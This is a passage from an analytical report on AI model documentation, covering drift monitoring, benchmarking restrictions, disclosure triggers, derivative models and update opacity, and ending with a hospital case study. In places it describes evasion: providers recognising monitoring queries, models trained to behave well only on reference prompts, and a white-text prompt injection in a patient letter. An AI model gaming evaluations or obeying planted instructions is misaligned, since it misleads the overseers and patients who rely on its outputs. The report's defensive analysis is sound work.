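Chauvin and colleagues used the method to monitor 189 API endpoints for more than four months in 2025. They compared each set of 24 hourly samples with the previous 24 and flagged a change only when S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models.

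Most of the endpoints served open-weight models, which explains only part of that imbalance. OpenAI, xAI and Azure had three suspected changes in about 11 endpoint-years of monitoring, or roughly one every four years per endpoint. The other providers had 34 in about 32 endpoint-years, or roughly one a year per endpoint. None of the suspected changes involved OpenAI's own API. When asked about earlier suspected changes, the hosts Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Fireworks and xAI didn't reply.

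The method can detect a change but can't tell whether the cause is a weaker safety filter or a new graphics card. Nobody has confirmed that all 37 changes were real. Only 23% of the endpoints that the team could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log probabilities. A dishonest provider could also recognise the monitoring requests and keep answering them with the old model.

### Contracts that restrict testing

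After an alarm, someone needs to repeat the safety tests, but the provider's contract may forbid it. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine developers as restricting outside benchmarking. Cohere explicitly prohibits access "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". The other five, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI, have broader terms about competing products that could plausibly extend to benchmarking.

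Counting both kinds of clause together probably makes the restrictions look more uniform than they are. A university researcher who measures refusal rates isn't building a rival chatbot, and outside groups regularly publish tests of these companies' models. But a researcher without a lawyer can't easily tell how a company will interpret a vague clause. In July 2025 Anthropic revoked OpenAI's API access under a competing-product clause, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among the concerns. That dispute was between two large rivals, so it is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat an academic.

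Terms of service may also restrict automated browsing of a chat interface. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this could stop other researchers from repeating their work. The problem particularly affects tests of the version that most people use.

Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith benchmarking by researchers and auditors. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a set period. Requiring no commercial purpose would exclude security companies such as Promptfoo, which do some of the fastest public testing. A rule based on what testers do with the results would cover more useful work. Testers should also give notice only after the test, so that the provider can't prepare for it. The safe harbour could also protect testers whom the EU's Code of Practice doesn't.

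### Three triggers for disclosure

Legal terms such as "substantially modified" leave developers to decide which changes count. Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing these terms with three kinds of trigger, each with its own duty.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on a fixed set of safety prompts, or a new dangerous capability | Repeat the full safety evaluation, and possibly reconsider the model's legal status |
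| Drift | A large enough change in the model's typical responses to many prompts | Update the documentation |
| Component | Any change to system prompts, filters, document retrieval, routing, tools, computing budget per answer, or the way text is split into tokens | Record the change in a disclosure log by a fixed deadline |

In the hypothetical case of the biological-weapons filter, the developer could probably adjust the filter without filing a new report in California. The component trigger would at least give customers a dated entry, which could be as short as "input filter for biology requests made stricter".

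However, all three triggers apply only when the system changes. The outside evaluator in that case found a new attack on a model and filter that hadn't changed, so none of the triggers would apply. The proposal would therefore need to supplement a rule like the EU Code's, which also covers new information.

The proposal leaves the thresholds open, and any number would be somewhat arbitrary. For example, a rule might require a full evaluation when the refusal rate on a fixed set of harmful prompts falls by two percentage points. If the set has 400 prompts and the model refuses 95% of them, chance alone could trigger the rule in up to about one in ten updates that don't affect refusals. With 4,000 prompts this would almost never happen, so the rule has to specify the size of the test as well as the threshold.

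Small changes can also add up. If a developer makes ten updates and each lowers the refusal rate by half a percentage point, no single update crosses the threshold, but the rate falls from 95% to 90%. The developer should compare each update with the snapshot described in the card, not with the previous update. For an alias that moves as often as deepseek-chat did, the choice of baseline could matter more than the exact threshold.

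An overall refusal rate can also hide a serious problem in one area. If 4% of the prompts concern child safety and the refusal rate for those falls from 95% to 55%, the overall rate drops by only 1.6 points. Separate limits for the most dangerous topics would catch this if each topic has enough prompts.

Developers could also game the triggers by training models to behave well on the reference prompts while their behaviour changes on other prompts. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the prompts or letting trusted outsiders use private ones, but accept that neither would eliminate the problem. Private prompts seem the better defence, although a developer may learn them over time from its API logs.

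Running the checks would cost a large developer almost nothing. Chauvin and colleagues mention DailyBench, an outside project that tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. The full evaluation that a capability trigger requires is much more expensive, since it can involve outside experts and weeks of work. A developer might postpone a useful safety improvement to avoid that expense. One solution would be to let developers release urgent fixes immediately and set a deadline for the evaluation afterwards.

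The component trigger needs no threshold, but it could produce a very long log. It also depends on each change happening at a definite time, and OpenAI trains its router continuously. A weekly figure for the share of messages that go to each model would be more useful to readers than an entry for every adjustment. Deployers would also need a way to filter the log, or they could easily miss the one change that affects their product among hundreds that don't.

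### Downloadable models and their descendants

Users of an open-weight model can keep an exact copy of the files, so nobody can replace their model without their knowledge. But when people modify the model and publish the result, they may leave out the original card's warnings.

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing them. About 67% had a model card, and the median card was about 238 words long. Models with known parents or descendants almost always had one, but a parent's card was on average roughly twice as long as its child's. About 30% of derivative models had cards with phrases such as "automatically generated", which suggests that software wrote at least part of the text.

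Laufer and colleagues measured the length of cards but didn't check whether particular warnings had disappeared. A short card may serve readers well if it links to the parent model's card, and a long one may consist mostly of benchmark scores. But when a program fills in a card from a template, the card is very unlikely to retain a known failure unless the template has a place for it.

Restrictions on use can disappear in the same way. Google's licence for its Gemma models prohibits certain uses, such as sexual chatbots, and requires anyone who distributes a modified version to include the licence. Derivatives of Gemma models that list a different licence most often list Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such provisions. Someone who downloads one of these derivatives could reasonably conclude that Google's restrictions no longer apply.

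A derivative model's card should list the parent model's known failures and state which of them the new developer has retested. Copying the parent's card in full isn't enough, because even training on cookery questions might weaken a chatbot's refusals, and the attack success rates on the parent's card would then be lower than the derivative's real rates.

Revisions to a model card are harder to pass on than the original warnings. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendant models across several generations when Laufer and colleagues collected their data. If IBM added a newly discovered jailbreak to Granite's card, the people who made those models might never hear of it, and some may have stopped maintaining them.

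Hugging Face could do much of this work automatically. Many derivatives already carry a tag that identifies their parent model, so the site could display a notice on their pages when the parent's developer reports a serious failure. The notice would have to name the version the developer tested and say that nobody had yet checked the derivative, since further training might have removed the failure or made it worse.

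## What different readers need from the card

A card can describe the exact model people are using and still be of little help to them. Suppose the museum's manager wants to let school groups use the chatbot. The card reports a 3% attack success rate on a public set of jailbreaks, for the current snapshot with the filter on. The manager needs to know what happens when thirty ten-year-olds try to make the chatbot swear, which the 3% figure doesn't measure, even though it is accurate.

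### Who reads a card, and why

| Reader | Decision | Facts it turns on | What current cards tend to offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Whether to use the model for a task, and which protections to add | Failures on that kind of task; which safeguards reach the deployer's product | Rates on general tests; lists of safeguards, with less on how well they work |
| Researcher | Whether anyone can check a result | Snapshot, prompts, settings, grader | Scores and a description of the method, seldom the settings or code |
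| Regulator | Whether a safety claim holds | The evidence, who produced it, and what would overturn the claim | Conclusions, sometimes with risk thresholds and the names of outside testers |
| Ordinary user | When not to rely on the model | Subjects on which it makes things up; what to double-check | Hallucination tests, deep inside a long document |

McGregor and colleagues used the example of WildGuard to argue that a general safety benchmark may not show a deployer which hazards a particular use will bring. A model that gets one date in a hundred wrong causes an argument in a pub quiz app, but in an app that reminds people to renew their car insurance, the same error rate leaves some of them uninsured. The developer can't work out the harm from the error rate, because the harm depends on who acts on the answer and whether anybody checks it first.

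Benchmarks can also mislead people about a model's general performance. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) analysed 26 popular benchmarks and identified 57 ways a benchmark could lead its users to a wrong or unsupported conclusion. Some involve bias or gaps in coverage, and others involve people's ability to understand the evidence. The paper also lists 196 possible mitigations, so benchmark designers can do a lot about these problems. But even a perfect benchmark wouldn't show the insurance app's developer the consequences of a wrong date. The most useful part of a card for deployers is often the list of known failures and the conditions in which they occur, because deployers can use it to decide what to test in their own product.

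Ordinary users mostly need to know when to double-check a model's answers, and averages are a poor guide to that. On its Transparency Hub, a website that summarizes its system cards, Anthropic (2026) reports a test in which Claude models answered factual questions without looking anything up and could decline to answer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave more right answers than Sonnet 5 but also slightly more wrong ones. Anthropic scores Sonnet 5.5 higher when weighing right answers against wrong ones.

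Whether a new model is better for a user depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. Suppose an old model gives 50 right answers and 10 wrong ones to 100 questions, and a new model gives 60 and 12. The new model is better for casual questions, but worse for anyone who would lose more from one wrong answer than they would gain from five right ones. Anthropic's test covered 41 subjects, and a user would want to know which ones the extra mistakes came from.

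### What developers publish

In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face and the documentation of five leading models, and found 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. A reader who searches a card for "limitations" and finds nothing can't conclude that the card doesn't describe any.

Over 90% of the Hugging Face cards covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 65% covered safety evaluation and about 60% covered out-of-scope uses, and the safety material was often superficial.

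Mamirov and colleagues also developed a 100-point score for documentation and used software to score 50 models. For each item, the software searches for public documents, and three language models vote on whether the coverage is detailed, a bare mention or absent. The whole evaluation cost less than $3. The models lost the most points on deception (148), hallucinations (124) and child safety (116). Each topic is worth 4 points per model, so the maximum loss on each was 200.

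The weights are odd for anyone interested in red teaming. Red-team results are worth 1 point and mitigations 4, while the training dataset is worth 7. Jailbreaks and adversarial robustness have separate entries worth 6 points together. A developer could therefore publish nothing about attacks or mitigations and still score 89. If a card already covers jailbreaks in detail, adding a newly discovered one would not change its score.

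*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is a larger project that relies on human judges. It scored 13 companies on 100 questions about their flagship models as of May 2025. Two people scored each answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. The mean score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. Some of that fall comes from harder questions, since 55 of the 100 were new and only nine were unchanged. But some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for example, had published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but no longer did so.

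For deployers, the details matter more than the total. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability evaluations, but only four published risk evaluations when they released the model. Companies scored highest, averaging 75%, on questions about protections further downstream, such as which defences against attacks they offer or recommend to other developers. Only three companies (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published tests of how well the mitigations from the model's own post-training worked. A deployer deciding whether to put a filter in front of one of the other ten companies' models would have had to guess how much the model could resist by itself.

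The Index counts anything a company makes public, including reports written for the Index. IBM scored 95, the highest in the project's history, but a customer who reads only IBM's model card may not find all the information behind that score. Companies have also become less willing to write reports for the Index. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit one, down from 74% in 2024. One company that declined thought this kind of transparency was inappropriate for companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers all sell to businesses.

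The two projects score xAI very differently. It averages about 80% in the Atlas but tied for last place in the Index with 14. This is partly because the Index scored Grok 3, while Mamirov and colleagues reviewed the card for the later Grok 4.1. The Index also includes 34 questions about data, computing power and other inputs, of which xAI answered at most three. Even so, *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) describes Grok 4.6 as the first Grok model with extensive documentation of any kind, which is hard to reconcile with 80% for its predecessors. The language models that judge the Atlas may score too generously. A deployer who saw only one of these scores would get a very incomplete impression.

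### Complete reporting and rigorous testing

Researchers need enough detail to repeat a test. In *EVALUATION CARDS*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and checked whether each included the basic settings needed to rerun the test. For most tests, these are the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, and the maximum length of the output. Tests of agents need a few more. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where developers and outsiders had both reported a model's results on the same benchmark, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers supplied none.

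These figures partly reflect how completely the database was filled in. If a developer printed the temperature in an appendix and nobody entered it, the setting counts as missing. This caution applies even more to the median benchmark, which had only 10.7% of the desired documentation, or three of 28 fields. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching benchmark card, a separate document that other software generates. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with a card were 93% complete and the others 11%. The median is probably low more because that software hadn't yet covered most benchmarks than because people document them carelessly.

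The missing settings matter because results for the same model can differ a lot. Three organisations reported scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. In 94 of 181 groups of results with more than one reporting organisation, the scores differed by more than 5% of the scale. If a card gives one of those scores without the settings, a researcher can't explain why the others differ.

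Reuel and colleagues warn of "safetywashing", in which developers may present a high completeness score as evidence of good testing. The score measures only whether the documentation is there, so a developer could score highly by fully documenting a brief, superficial red-team exercise. To discourage this misreading, Evaluation Cards have no grades or pass marks, though Reuel and colleagues admit that this can't fully prevent it. Readers decide for themselves whether a score is good enough, since that depends on the use and the jurisdiction.

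Regulators have the most reason to heed the warning. In the hypothetical case of the biological-weapons filter, the launch card could have been complete and its safety claim would still have failed when an outsider found a working attack. Regulators need to know which result the claim rests on and what would count against it. Seven of the 13 companies in the 2025 Index published thresholds for unacceptable risk, and five named the outside parties they hired to evaluate risks. With a threshold, a regulator can at least ask whether a new finding crosses it.

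### What readers do with cards

All this research measures what developers publish and contains little direct evidence about readers. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 people who evaluate models or work on policy, and asked them to think aloud while exploring the tool. One called the time it saved "huge". However, the team recruited participants through its own contacts and has yet to do systematic usability testing. The paper profiles three typical users (a technical evaluator, a policy actor and a model developer), but not deployers or ordinary users.

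In an earlier experiment on writing model cards, described in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) gave 16 data scientists a tool that prompts them to document a model as they build it. They found that the tool led participants to think more carefully about ethics and context. This is useful for getting better cards written, but it doesn't show whether cards help readers make better choices. Bhat and colleagues also mention work on "interactive model cards", which is more relevant to that question because it concerns non-experts making decisions about a model.

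Until someone tests formats directly, arguments about which is best rest largely on common sense. Researchers could run such a test fairly easily by giving one group of product managers a 200-page card and another group a two-page summary, then counting how many in each group notice a known failure that affects their product.

### Update opacity

An update can also make experienced users' knowledge of a model misleading. Suppose a doctor enters a patient's symptoms into a diagnostic system and gets one diagnosis, then enters identical symptoms for a second patient after an update and gets a different one. The newer diagnosis isn't necessarily better, and the doctor can't question the system about the change.

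In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, Hatherley (2025) uses the term "update opacity" for cases where even experts can't explain why a model's current version gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input. Hatherley cites research in which people working with an AI system did sharply worse after an update. They had learned when to trust the old version, and their performance recovered only as they got used to the new one.

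Hatherley doubts that revised model cards solve this. The example card for the toxicity classifier in the original 2018 proposal compares two versions, but such comparisons are too broad to help someone decide a particular case. Hatherley also considers "update cards", which would list changes in a model's performance, training data, limitations and biases. Developers could hardly maintain them for a system that changes every other day. The cards would also give busy people more to read, and would describe the model's general characteristics rather than the differences in its reasoning.

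This argument is convincing about why an answer changed, since a developer who doesn't know the reason can't explain it in any document. But many readers could make good use of a plain account of what changed. The staff of the dating app discussed earlier don't need to know why Claude Opus 5.5 got worse at handling conversations about surveillance in order to test for it.

Hatherley discusses a measure that would help here, the compatibility score:

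C = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version gets right)

Suppose the old version gets 900 of 1,000 test cases right and the new version gets 930. If the new version still gets 850 of the original 900 right, then C, the share of previously correct answers that stay correct, is 94.4%. The card would report a gain of three percentage points, which is the net result of 80 corrected mistakes and 50 new ones. The new mistakes are more dangerous because they occur where users had learned not to check.

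A developer can use red-team results to count the attacks that the old version resisted but the new one doesn't. This takes no extra testing if the developer has already run the same attacks on both versions. Including a few of these attacks in the card, where that is safe, might help users more than additional averages would.

Readers also need to know which version an entry refers to. All 13 companies in the 2025 Index had a changelog, but Wan and colleagues found that six had not published a protocol for naming and retiring versions.

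### Long cards and short ones

Campsie and colleagues collected 22 model and system cards totaling about 476,000 words. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, which takes about two hours to read at 250 words a minute, while the median card on Hugging Face takes about a minute. A deployer comparing four models would need a full working day to read their system cards.

Much of the length is necessary because a usable red-team result needs its configuration, attempts and judge, and a card may include dozens of such results. But readers will find a fact on page 140 only if they get that far or know what to search for. Developers and outside groups have tried several ways to make the important parts easier to find.

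Campsie and colleagues set out to fit the most useful findings about each model onto something the size of a Pokémon card. The format suits people who want to compare models quickly, but it needs results that different developers measured in the same way, and few exist. Developers often run different tests, or run the same test with different settings. On several popular benchmarks, the best models now score so close to the maximum that the differences mean little. A small comparison card would be more reliable if it gave plain facts, such as whether the developer has published a prompt-injection rate for agents and when it last revised the card.

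Evaluation Cards offer two views of the same record. The research view lists missing settings by name. The summary view, meant for policy staff and other non-technical readers, replaces the list with a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." It also gives each benchmark's purpose, main caveat and intended use. Readers can switch views, so no information is lost. However, the record covers evaluation results, so a deployer can't use it to find out what the developer did about a failure.

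Anthropic's Transparency Hub includes failures and safeguards. It explains tests in everyday language and often cites the system card section with the details, so a reader can get the main result in a minute and then go straight to the evidence. The summaries for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 also explain why Anthropic raised its estimate of alignment risk in August 2026, so readers don't have to find the Risk Report.

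Anthropic weakens these summaries by choosing different topics for different models. The Sonnet 5.5 summary covers political even-handedness and honesty, while the Haiku 5.5 summary covers elections and the safety of agents. A customer choosing between the two models can't compare their honesty without opening both system cards. Anthropic may have sensible reasons for each choice, but a developer that chooses topics separately for each model can also leave out an embarrassing one.

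A fixed rule would reduce that problem. For instance, a summary could include every safety test on which the model did clearly worse than its predecessor. The executive summary of the Opus 5.5 card already does this for several regressions. Readers would still need the long card to check the claims, but few would have to read it from the beginning.

### A hospital considers Claude Haiku 5.5

Suppose a hospital receives 2,000 letters a week from family doctors and patients, and wants a model to summarise each one before an appointment. It is considering Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic released in October 2026 for "high-volume work like summarization". The hospital would send letters through the API, and the model would have no access to email or patient records. Staff begin with the summary on the Transparency Hub.

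| Question | What the Hub summary offers | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Is this an intended use? | Summarisation is; for acceptable uses there is a link to the Usage Policy | Read what the policy requires for health care |
| How often does a summary omit or invent a drug, dose or allergy? | No result | Search the full card, then test on old letters |
| Can text in a letter manipulate the summary? | Prompt-injection rates for coding, tool use and operating a computer | Test with letters in the hospital's own format |
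| Will the model refuse letters about overdoses or abuse? | Refusal rates for legitimate election and security requests only | Include such letters in the test |
| Can it read scanned letters? | It accepts images; no accuracy figure | Test scans separately |
| Which safeguards apply through the API? | The agent tests mostly ran without Anthropic's extra product safeguards | Ask Anthropic which ones the hospital would get |
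| How will staff learn about changes to the model? | No information | Request a fixed snapshot and ask about notice |

Anthropic notes that the Hub covers only some of its evaluations, so a gap in this table doesn't mean the full system card has one too. Even so, the hospital should be careful about accepting the factual-question test that Anthropic describes for Sonnet 5.5 as an answer to the question about drugs and allergies, because that test measures what a model remembers. A model can know a lot about penicillin and still leave a patient's penicillin allergy out of a summary.

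The prompt-injection results are more helpful, though none fits exactly. In a test that allowed up to 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 7.1% of the time against Haiku 5.5, compared with 83.2% for Haiku 4.5 and 1.0% for Opus 5.5. Most of the remaining weakness was in operating a computer through its screen, which the hospital doesn't need; the rate there was 24.4%. The closest match may be tool use, where the rate was 4.0%. A patient who wants an earlier appointment could add a line in white type telling the model to call the case urgent. Without tools, the model couldn't change the booking, but its summary might mislead whoever does.

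Once the hospital has permission to use old letters for testing, it could have clinicians check summaries of 300 of them. Even if they find no serious omissions, the true rate could be as high as 1%, or 20 letters a week, which is too many for the summary to replace the letter. The hospital could display the original next to the summary and have staff take medicines and allergies directly from the letter, using the model to summarise only the rest. It should also keep the 300 letters so that, when Anthropic releases the next Haiku, staff can run them again and read the summaries that changed.
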